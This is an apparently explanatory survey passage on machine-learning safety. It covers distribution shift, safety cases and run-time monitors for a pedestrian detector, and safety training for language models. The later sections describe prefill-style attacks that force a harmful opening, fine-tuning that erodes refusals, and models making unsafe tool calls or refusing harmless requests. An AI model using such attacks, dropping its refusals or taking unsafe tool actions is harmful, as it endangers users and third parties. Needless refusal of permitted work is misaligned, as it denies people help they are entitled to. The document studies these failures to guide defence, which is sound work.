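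Accuracy can fall sharply on shifted data even when it follows a straight line against accuracy on familiar data. If shifted accuracy on the probit scale is 0.7 times familiar accuracy, a model that is right 95% of the time on familiar data is right about 87% of the time on shifted data, and one at 99% falls to about 95%. The better model remains better, but measuring the line directly requires labelled results from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating it from how often pairs of models agree on unlabelled data. This would be risky in fog, where two detectors may agree because they both miss the same people.

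Miller and colleagues found an exception in medicine. Networks that recognised tumour tissue with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals were between about 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% accurate at a new one. Strong data augmentation narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

Later researchers found datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy in a new setting. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, warn that on such datasets, anyone who chooses models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones for the new setting. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce this inverse relation. A model may use those features to fit the wrong labels, and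 it then makes more errors when the features change.

An average can also hide a reversal. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the hospital where both were developed, and a second hospital tests them on 1,000 patients.

| Patients at the second hospital | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|
| 750 patients | 600 | 630 |
| The other 250 | 240 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | 840 | 780 |

One model can be more accurate than another overall but less accurate for most patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in chest X-rays, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained 1,800 models on four collections to separate normal from abnormal images and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones had a correlation of 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of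 the new collection, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on this subset.

The researchers used a program to search for the subset with the lowest correlation, so a negative figure is partly a product of the search. However, they confirmed the negative correlation on models that the search had not used. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Patients with certain lung-lining conditions were more common in the subset. In some collections, such subsets were much smaller, and in one set of sketches they made up 6% of the images.

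Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a reasonable way to discard weak models when the shift resembles one where models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data. It is a poor basis for a safety claim about a new hospital, where a shortcut may stop working. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show this correlation because they lack the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test.

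### Being right every time

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a model fails occasionally on everything or always on the same few cases. To find out, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions were grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

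The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 86% of the families. Small differences between models grew under this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families.

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in certain questions, which they often got wrong again when retested. But failing one variant was only weakly correlated with failing the others (0.09 to 0.20 among the 12 best models). A tester therefore learns much more from trying a new variant than from repeating the same question.

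Different models often failed on the same variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with a single question about spatial positions, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. A second model from another company may therefore be a weaker backup than its accuracy suggests.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned longer, its family score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision questions.

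Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly without tools, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants.

The detector's team can use the same measure. They could film people in different coats walking in different directions at one foggy crossing, and count the crossing as passed only if the detector finds every person in time.

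### Signs that a reported gain is not real

A reader can check a claimed improvement against this list. Any one of these faults can create a gain that disappears in use.

- The new method had more training, a newer network or more careful tuning than the baseline.
- The researchers chose the settings with target labels, or don't explain how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a rule for this choice as incomplete.
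- Scenes, patients or altered copies appear in both training and test data, or the pre-training data included the test images.
- The test changes resemble the training transformations, as when a model trained on artificial haze faces only artificial haze.
- The report gives an average but no results for rare conditions and classes.
- The confidence interval treats video frames or copies as independent cases, or there is no interval.
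- The team tried many versions on one test set and reported the best. If 20 detectors all miss 20% of pedestrians and their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will appear to miss about 14% in a test of 150.
- A model similar to the one under test supplied the labels.
- Detection improved, but nobody measured whether the car brakes in time.

### A safety argument for the detector, and an attack on it

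A safety case has to connect such results to a claim about harm. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend tracing each safety goal through measurable requirements to its supporting evidence, so an assessor can see what fails if one piece of evidence is wrong.

Suppose the team wants to launch its system for use on clear days, clear nights and foggy days with visibility of at least 100 metres. Its main claim is that the risk of hitting a pedestrian in these conditions stays below the car maker's limit. Five further claims, with figures invented for this example, support the main one.

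| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The listed conditions describe the city | 97% of 2,000 randomly chosen street images fit one of them |
| The training data cover each condition | Every cell of the coverage table has reached its target |
| The detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians in each condition | No misses in 300 real encounters per condition, in districts used for neither training nor adaptation |
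| The car recognises conditions outside the list | A fog check switched the detector off in 95 of 100 drives through dense fog |
| Radar finds the people whom the detector misses | Radar found 99% of pedestrians in its own test |

A sceptical assessor would start with the 3% of images that fit no cell in the coverage table. If they show snow, and the detector misses half the people in snow, they add 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which is more than the whole allowance. The assessor would also ask how many of the table's examples are copies of sunny scenes with haze added. Having examples in every cell makes good performance more plausible, but the assessor still needs test results to confirm it.

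If the team filmed the 300 foggy encounters on 12 mornings, and the detector's success depends mainly on the type of fog, the evidence is closer to 12 cases than to 300, and the upper limit on the failure rate could be as high as 22%. If the pedestrians were adult volunteers, the test shows nothing about children. The team has also made three claims, each with a 5% risk of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong could reach 14%. Keeping the combined risk to 5% would take about 410 encounters without a failure in each condition.

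The fog check failed in five of 100 drives, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The check uses the same camera as the detector, so the two may fail together.

The team's argument depends mostly on its claim about radar. If a fleet meets 10,000 pedestrians a day in fog, a 1% miss rate means 100 misses a day. The team multiplies this rate by radar's 1% miss rate to get one joint miss in 10,000 encounters, which is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If radar also misses 20% of the people whom the detector misses, perhaps because they are small or partly hidden by a parked van, the joint rate is one in 500. The team tested each sensor separately, so it has no evidence on whether the failures are independent. The National Academies describe the same weakness across the field, where methods for testing complete systems lag behind methods for testing models.

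Running both sensors through the same encounters would show whether they fail together, but confirming a joint miss rate of at most one in 10,000 would take 30,000 independent encounters with no joint misses. Until that testing is done, an assessor could more readily accept the detector as an aid to an attentive driver than as a replacement for one. The car safety standard ISO 26262 makes a similar distinction. It bases the required level of safety on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone can control it. According to Lohn's summary, in frequent, life-threatening situations, a normally controllable failure requires level C, while one that is difficult to control requires level D, where the tolerable failure rate is about ten times lower.

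## Watching for change in use, and restricting or updating the function

A safety case covers the conditions the team tested, but conditions can change after launch. A camera lens may get scratched, the city may replace its street lamps, or winter may bring denser fog than the team tested. A run-time monitor is a program that runs alongside the learned function and checks for such changes, so that the system or its makers can restrict or update the function.

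### What a monitor can measure

Some monitors check whether a single input resembles the training data. The function's own score is a poor guide to this, but developers can train several models on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The models tend to agree on familiar inputs and to differ on unfamiliar ones. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this to driving. Each model q_k estimates how likely an expert driver would be to take a path y in scene x, and the monitor calculates the variance across the models:

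u(y) = Var_k[log q_k(y | x)]

The car then takes the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three models score a swerve at −1, −2 and −9, and braking at −3, −3 and −4. The swerve has the best single score, but its worst score is −9, so the car brakes. If the models' scores differ too much for every path, the car signals the driver to help. On real recordings from Boston, this rule predicted experts' paths with an average error about 10% lower than a single model's. The method gives no warning when all the models make the same mistake.

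Other monitors compare a window of recent inputs with the training data. In *SafeML*, Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues store the distribution of each class during training, collect new inputs in a buffer, and measure the distance between the two. The system keeps relying on the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to another method or calls a person if it is large. New inputs can only be grouped by class using the classifier's own predictions, so this check, like the earlier tests on the detector's scores, can overlook people in fog whom the detector misses. The buffer also takes time to fill. At ten images a second, collecting 300 images takes 30 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 400 metres. Window tests are therefore better suited to detecting a dirty lens or a new hospital scanner than a sudden fog bank.

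A monitor can also predict failure directly. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained networks to predict from recent camera images whether a simulated racing car would still be on the track some frames later. Predicting further ahead leaves more time to react but is less reliable. A network that judged directly from the images called 27% of unsafe cases safe at 60 frames ahead, 39% at 120 and 54% at 180. A network that first forecast what would happen and then judged the forecast made this error in 17%, 24% and 35% of unsafe cases. Training such predictors takes many examples of failure, which a simulator can supply but which are rare on real roads.

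### An alarm with a 1% false rate

Suppose a monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of safe images and catches 90% of dangerous ones, and that one image in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million images, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At ten images a second, a false alarm occurs every ten seconds on average, and a driver would soon ignore the monitor or switch it off.

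The developers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more dangers. The table uses invented figures for a million images.

| False alarm rate | Dangerous images caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 75 of 100 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 50 of 100 | 100 | 33% |

Waiting for three alarms in a row filters out fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because successive images look alike and whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause another. At a false alarm rate of 1%, three in a row would start at one safe image in a million if the alarms were independent, but at one in 400 if each had a 50% chance of continuing into the next image.

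As with the fire alarm, the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With 111 false alarms for each real one, responding to every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed danger is more than 111 times as harmful as an unnecessary response. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but calling the driver every ten seconds would not. A car can therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for handing over control.

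### Responses to an alarm

The most cautious responses take the decision away from the function, and the least cautious change the function itself:

1. **Hand over to a person.** A doctor can read an X-ray without the model's help. A driver may need several seconds to understand the situation, and five seconds at 50 km/h is about 70 metres. This fails if the warning comes immediately before the impact, as it did in some of the Tesla crashes.
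2. **Slow down or stop.** This needs no attentive driver and gives the sensors more time, but another vehicle may hit a car that stops in fog.
3. **Narrow the operating domain.** The makers can exclude a condition for the whole fleet, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off faster roads where flooding was likely. They need a way to recognise the condition before a car enters it.
4. **Collect and label the new cases.** Alarms show which images to label first. The team also needs a random sample from drives without alarms, to find what the monitor missed.
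5. **Retrain.** This may remove the cause of the errors, but it takes time and produces a new function that needs its own tests.

### Adaptation during operation

In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts itself to incoming unlabelled data while in use, so nobody has to label anything first. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, describe the simplest form, a method called Tent. It minimises the entropy of the model's predictions,

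E(x) = −Σ_c f(c | x) log f(c | x)

where f(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Confident predictions have low entropy, so Tent makes the model more confident. In a network with batch normalisation, Tent does the following for each batch of images:

1. The network's normalisation layers rescale each internal feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They calculate both from the current batch instead of using values from training.
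2. The same layers multiply the result by a number γ and add a number β. One training step adjusts γ and β to lower the batch's average entropy and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.
3. The network keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

Rescaling may undo much of the effect of an even haze, because haze narrows the spread of brightness and rescaling widens it again. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured how much each step contributes under the 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C. Rescaling alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and the full Tent method raised it by 13.3. Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67% under the hardest condition, but lowered it in six of the 75, including the faintest fog, where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. Accuracy did not collapse over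 256 batches. The experiment used one network and one dataset of tiny images, and most batches held 200 images.

### Small batches, unbalanced batches and long runs

A self-driving car can't wait for 200 images before braking, and it may drive for an hour without meeting a pedestrian. Niu and colleagues tested such conditions on the most strongly corrupted images in ImageNet-C. Without adaptation, accuracy was 30.6% for a ResNet50 network and 29.9% for a vision transformer, a newer design. The table gives the accuracy of both networks with Tent and with SAR², the researchers' own method.

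| Incoming images | ResNet50, Tent | ResNet50, SAR² | Transformer, Tent | Transformer, SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 21.5% | 53.8% | 47.7% | 67.4% |
| Sorted by class | 22.0% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 64.6% |
| All 15 corruptions mixed together | 13.4% | 43.3% | 16.5% | 61.2% |
| Sorted by class, one corruption after another, no reset | 0.4% | 49.3% | 2.3% | 63.4% |

Both networks in the table calculate their normalisation statistics within each image. A ResNet50 that calculates them across the batch did even worse with Tent. Its accuracy fell from 18.0% to 0.1% when images arrived one at a time, and to 2.1% when they arrived sorted by class. In fog, with one image at a time, Tent cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 in the table from 33.6% to 1.4% but raised the transformer's from 47.2% to 66.4%.

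Accuracy near zero usually means the model has collapsed and gives almost every image the same label. Collapse minimises Tent's objective, because a model that always gives the same answer with full confidence has zero entropy. An hour of empty motorway would push the pedestrian detector towards this behaviour. SAR² ignores images with very uncertain predictions, favours parameter values where a small change barely alters the entropy, and penalises internal features that lean towards one class.

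Errors can also build up slowly. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) studied this in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, using long image streams in which one corruption fades into the next. On the hardest streams, a transformer's accuracy fell from 14.8% without adaptation to 1.2% with ETA, a method that minimises entropy on selected images. Restoring all the original parameters at fixed intervals raised accuracy to 23.3%, but each reset also erased useful learning. Their method instead measures how far the predictions concentrate on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets only the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the excess is larger. Accuracy reached 24.5% with ETA and 28.1% with a stronger base method, which still misclassified most images.

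Self-training with a slow teacher has similar problems on long runs. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that such methods lost at least 1% of accuracy in 21 of 40 long tests. This happened in only three tests with an "intransigent" teacher, which is not updated from the student, though such a teacher can also limit useful adaptation. The method in *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts to single images but still checks for collapse by regularly reclassifying a bank of stored examples and measuring the largest share assigned to one class.

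Restarting from the original parameters for every image stops errors from building up, but it loses what the model learned from earlier images, and methods that do this can be slow. MEMO, one such method, makes many altered copies of an image and adjusts the model until its average prediction over the copies is confident. Mao and colleagues used MEMO on the part of their monitor that judges forecast images. It cut the share of unsafe cases called safe from 53% to 7% on 500 unfamiliar images from the racing car, but only from 22% to 17% in a similar test with a balancing pole. Niu and colleagues timed MEMO at about 1.1 seconds per image and Tent at about 0.002 seconds. *Tempora* (2026) points out that most evaluations wait for a method to finish before supplying the next batch. Under real deadlines, a slow method misses inputs or answers too late.

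### The assessor's objection

The case for adaptation is that a fixed function is also untested in conditions nobody foresaw, and that adaptation can help most where the original function does worst. An assessor would object that the function in use is no longer the one that was tested. If the detector found everyone in 300 encounters, that result applies only to the parameters it had that day. After a week of self-adjustment, two cars that left the factory with the same software contain different functions. Investigators could not reproduce a crash unless the car had recorded its parameters.

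Adaptation can also improve accuracy while weakening other safeguards. In one of Niu and colleagues' tests, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 29.9% to 47.9%, but its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 7.0 to 22.3 points. Such confidence scores would be less useful to a car that slows down when its detector is unsure. Adding the penalty on features that lean towards one class cut the calibration error to 4.9 points, so this problem may be avoidable.

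Developers can answer part of the objection by testing the adaptation procedure as well as the starting function. They would run it through hundreds of recorded drives, including long ones with no pedestrians, and restore the tested parameters before every trip. They could also run the tested version alongside the adapted one and brake if either finds a person. If the adapted version collapsed, the car would still brake for anyone the tested version found, although it would need more computing power and would make more unnecessary stops. Without such protection, the assessor's case is stronger when a missed detection can kill someone. Adaptation is easier to defend where errors do little harm and somebody checks the results.

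### Forgetting and regression tests

Most developers of safety-critical systems can instead retrain away from the road, test the result and send the same version to every car. The new version may forget old conditions, because training on fog changes parameters that the detector also uses on clear days. Keeping old examples in the training set reduces this. Developers can also add a penalty for changing important parameters:

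L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ estimates how much the old performance depends on parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a parameter is now 0 and the loss on the new data is (θ − 4)². Without the penalty, training would move the parameter to 4. With the penalty, it moves only to 1 if λF is 3, and to about 3.6 if λF is 0.1. Lim and colleagues use a penalty of this form to recover useful learning after a reset.

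A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same stored cases to find what the update broke. Suppose the old detector finds 980 of 1,000 people and the new one finds 985. The new one could have found 15 people the old one missed, but missed 10 the old one found. If those 10 are all children, or all people crossing at night, the team should hold back the update despite the better total. New cases should be added to the test set after each incident, and some should stay hidden from the developers.

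### Learning from human takeovers on buses

Moments when a human driver takes over can show developers where an automated vehicle needs to improve. In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used them to retrain the planner for autonomous buses on fixed city routes. The planner is the software that chooses the path, and they had first trained it on about a million samples of human driving. Drivers often take over for reasons unrelated to the planner, so the researchers replayed each event in simulation and kept 756 cases in which the planner consistently failed.

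The researchers then made altered copies of each case. In safe copies, they moved the bus slightly or removed road users who did not affect its path. In unsafe copies, they made changes such as adding a braking vehicle ahead or pushing the bus towards a collision. Training made the planner's internal representation of the original case more like that of the safe copy and less like that of the unsafe one. The planner also learned to imitate the human's correction, with a penalty for moving too far from its previous behaviour.

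On more than 2,500 simulated scenarios based on past takeovers, the original planner scored 44.6 on a combined measure of safety, comfort and progress. Retraining directly on the takeovers raised the score to 51.5, and the full method raised it to 69.7. Direct retraining left the collision rate at about 5.5% of scenarios, while the full method lowered it to 3.5%. The paper reports an overall gain of 48.6%, but its scores show gains of 35% over direct retraining and 56% over the original planner.

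To guard against forgetting, the procedure keeps the old version on the buses unless a new one passes tests on both ordinary driving and takeovers. However, the published results cover only takeovers, so they don't show whether ordinary driving got worse. Takeovers also reveal only the dangers that a driver noticed, so a planner trained on them could still repeat a mistake that went unnoticed because no other vehicle was in the way.

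### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get advance approval for certain updates. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make these changes without a new application for each one.

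The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It applies to devices with AI components across the three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to existing ones, De Novo review for new types of lower-risk device, and premarket approval for the riskiest. The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, and such guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new application.

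For example, the maker of a pneumonia model might plan to retrain it every six months on newly labelled X-rays from the same types of scanner. The plan could require a test at hospitals that supplied no training data, and forbid release if the retrained model misses more cases in any age group than the previous version. Extending the model from adults to children would fall outside that plan.

Such a plan addresses much of the assessor's objection, because the maker tests each version before patients depend on it. Writing one for a model that adjusts itself after every batch would be much harder. The plan would have to limit how much the parameters can change and specify automatic checks that detect a collapse before the next patient's scan.

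## Language models: safety training with scarce data and in new domains

Forgetting is a particular risk for language models because developers routinely retrain one general model for new work. The general model learned to refuse harmful requests mostly from examples of ordinary conversation. People may then use it in languages its safety training barely covered, or have it act through software tools instead of only writing answers.

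### How a model learns to refuse

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on requests x paired with good answers y, by minimising

L(θ) = −E[Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t)]

Here π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the correct token at position t, given the request x and the earlier tokens y_<t. The examples include both ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). Work from 2023 found that making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful requests. Many developers add a second stage that trains the model to favour answers that people or another model prefer.

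Safety training fails when the model helps with a harmful request (a missed harm) or refuses a harmless one (a needless refusal). A model that refuses everything has no missed harms, so the rate of either failure is hard to interpret without the other.

Safety examples are scarce for most languages. *LSR* (2026) found no published study that systematically tested safety in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo. Examples are also scarce in specialist fields. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, 2026) had few standard safety tests to choose from in law and finance, so they had another model write 2,000 candidate requests for each field. After checking these by hand, they kept 201 for law and 142 for finance. Tasks carried out with tools were also poorly covered in the safety training of Claude 4, Anthropic's 2025 family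 of models. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) report that nearly all of the practice tasks that taught it to avoid harm were chats without tools.

### Translated and model-written examples

Developers can translate existing examples, paraphrase them or have a model write new ones. They should translate both harmful and harmless examples, just as they should add artificial fog to street images with and without pedestrians. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful text whose developers at first translated only harmful examples. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Balancing harmful and harmless examples within each language fixed this.

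Paraphrasing a request can change whether a model should refuse it. "How do I poison rats?" and "How do I poison my neighbour's dog?" differ by a few words, but only the second should be refused. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds multilingual safety examples from templates and measures needless refusals with harmless requests that closely match harmful ones. Its tests include 16 languages held out of training.

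*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a small classifier that checks a language model's answers for harm in 17 languages. On 29,053 test answers, adding generated training examples cut missed harms from 1,531 to 360 and false alarms from 1,999 to 1,482. About one answer in six was harmful, so the miss rate fell from roughly 32% to 7%, and the false alarm rate from 8% to 6%. The developers based the new examples on failures from this benchmark, so the gain elsewhere is probably smaller. Harm is much rarer in ordinary use, so most alarms there would probably be false, like those of the monitor in the previous section.

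Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse many harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own generated refusals of harmful political requests. The model then failed to refuse almost no harmful requests, even on other subjects, but it also refused most of the harmless requests in a test of needless refusals. The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, as in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026). Each study used its own tests, so the rates are comparable only within a study.

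| Study | Safety training | Missed harms | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety for Whom?* | Before the added training | 26.3% | 2% |
| | Self-generated refusals | 0.14% | 74% |
| *Self-Mined Hardness* | Harmful requests only | 2.1–3.1% | 32–36% |
| | Equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | 5.1–7.9% | 14–17% |
| *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment* | 1,400 safety examples, 600 harmless look-alikes | 1.15% | 5.0% |
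| | 1,400 of each | 1.05% | 1.6% |

In the last study, needless refusals fluctuated between 2.0% and 4.2% at intermediate sizes, so part of the fall may be due to chance.

The choice of harmless examples matters as well as their number. In one experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), pairing the refusals with a generic set of instructions raised needless refusals from 10% to 67%. Harmless examples containing the same phrases that had come to trigger refusals gave a much better balance. The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found fewer needless refusals when the training answers gave only reasons, without a phrase such as "I can't help", at every training set size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

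Small teams can find it hard to measure these effects. For a Brazilian-Portuguese model, *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that needless refusals fell from 11 of 34 test requests (32.4%) to 2 (5.9%) as the share of general data rose from 10% to 50%. With so few requests, the rise to 4 refusals at a 60% share could easily be noise.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

A model's safety can depend on the first few words of its answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

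If h is a harmful answer and h₁ its first token, then

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h_>1 | x, h₁)

Training can make this product very small by lowering only the first factor. Suppose the first factor is 0.1% and the second is 90%. The harmful answer is then very unlikely, but if random sampling or a determined user gets the model past the first token, it will probably finish the answer.

Qi and colleagues wrote training examples that lower the second factor. Each consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The resulting text breaks off abruptly in the middle of a harmful answer, which human writers would hardly ever produce, so ordinary training data lack it. The loss is

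L = 0.2 × E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

In half the cases k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′, to keep the model from changing how it responds to them.

With only 256 such examples, the share of harmful answers after a forced bad start of 40 tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. This test resembles the training, since 40 lies within the range of k. The share also fell under two other kinds of attack on the same test requests, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%, so the benefit extended, though unevenly, to attacks that the examples don't imitate. Judges preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model slightly less often than before, 49.5% of the time compared with 51.8%.

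Later work has sought the same depth by other means. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and reports 2.7 times as much suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 as with standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful text more clearly as an answer goes on, and that inserting the tokens that normally open an answer makes this signal easy to read.

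### When harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. A follow-up study by Qi and colleagues suggests that this happens because fine-tuning can quickly change the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, where safety training had most of its effect. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Adding a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens held the rate to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. The rate for a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, barely changed even without the penalty.

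Fine-tuning can make newer models less safe too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on mathematics problems. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on seven tasks each and found that training in steps ten times as large generally improved task results but reduced safety more. A developer who tunes only for the task will therefore tend to choose the less safe setting. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that three families of medically fine-tuned models were less safe than the models they came from, while one was safer.

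Mixing safety examples into the new training data is the simplest remedy, but no fixed amount is always enough. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples helped in some combinations of model and task and did harm in others. They then chose examples by what the model lacked, much as active learning does:

1. They recorded the model's internal representation of some refusals and some harmful answers, and averaged each group.
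2. They scored any answer by its similarity to the average refusal minus its similarity to the average harmful answer.
3. For each candidate example, they subtracted the score of the model's own answer from the score of the safe answer supplied with it.
4. They kept the examples with the largest difference, where the model had most to learn.

After researchers added safety examples equal to 1% of the task data, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers in 59.2% of tests with random examples and in 13.7% with examples chosen this way. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding more examples reduced harm by smaller and smaller amounts, while needless refusals rose.

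Chhabra and colleagues repair a model without any safety examples from its new field. They compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and call the average difference r₁ the refusal direction. They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α r₁r₁ᵀW̃

where W̃ is the part of W most active on harmful requests and α sets the strength. In a preliminary test on a medical model, with W itself in place of W̃, one automated attack succeeded 4% of the time instead of 31%. Before the repair, the same model had refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so a test with those alone would have shown no problem.

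### Gaps between languages

*HaloGuard 2.0* missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 4.6% in English, even after the added training. *LSR* cites earlier work in which safety training cut language models' own harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of data, but by only 20% in languages with little.

A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading in a language the model understands poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four fairly small models that could call a retrieval tool. They gave harmful answers to 64.3% of requests in English and 52.7% in four languages with less data, but they could identify the aim of 99.2% of the English requests, against 10% to 48% in the other four languages. Real refusals made up 70.1% of the English answers labelled harmless, compared with 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where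 many of the rest were misunderstandings or unusable text. Such a model could become more dangerous as its grasp of the language improves.

Some safety gaps apparently arise because models do not act on information they have, rather than because of poor understanding. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with less data but still answered harmless ones. Their internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. More English examples may not fix this. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data from well-resourced languages did not carry over reliably without examples in the target language.

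Translated benchmarks are also a weak test of safety. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues that they miss harm that people express in locally specific ways. Even the choice of languages can make a model look safer than it is. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Yoruba is the only truly low-resource language among the 14 in PolyRefuse, a common test set.

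### From chat to tool use

A model that uses tools can do harm even if it writes nothing harmful. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same 384 harmful requests, both in chat and with tools for finance, health care, education or law. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected data without approval.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on a request refused in chat | The same, with safety instructions |
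|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

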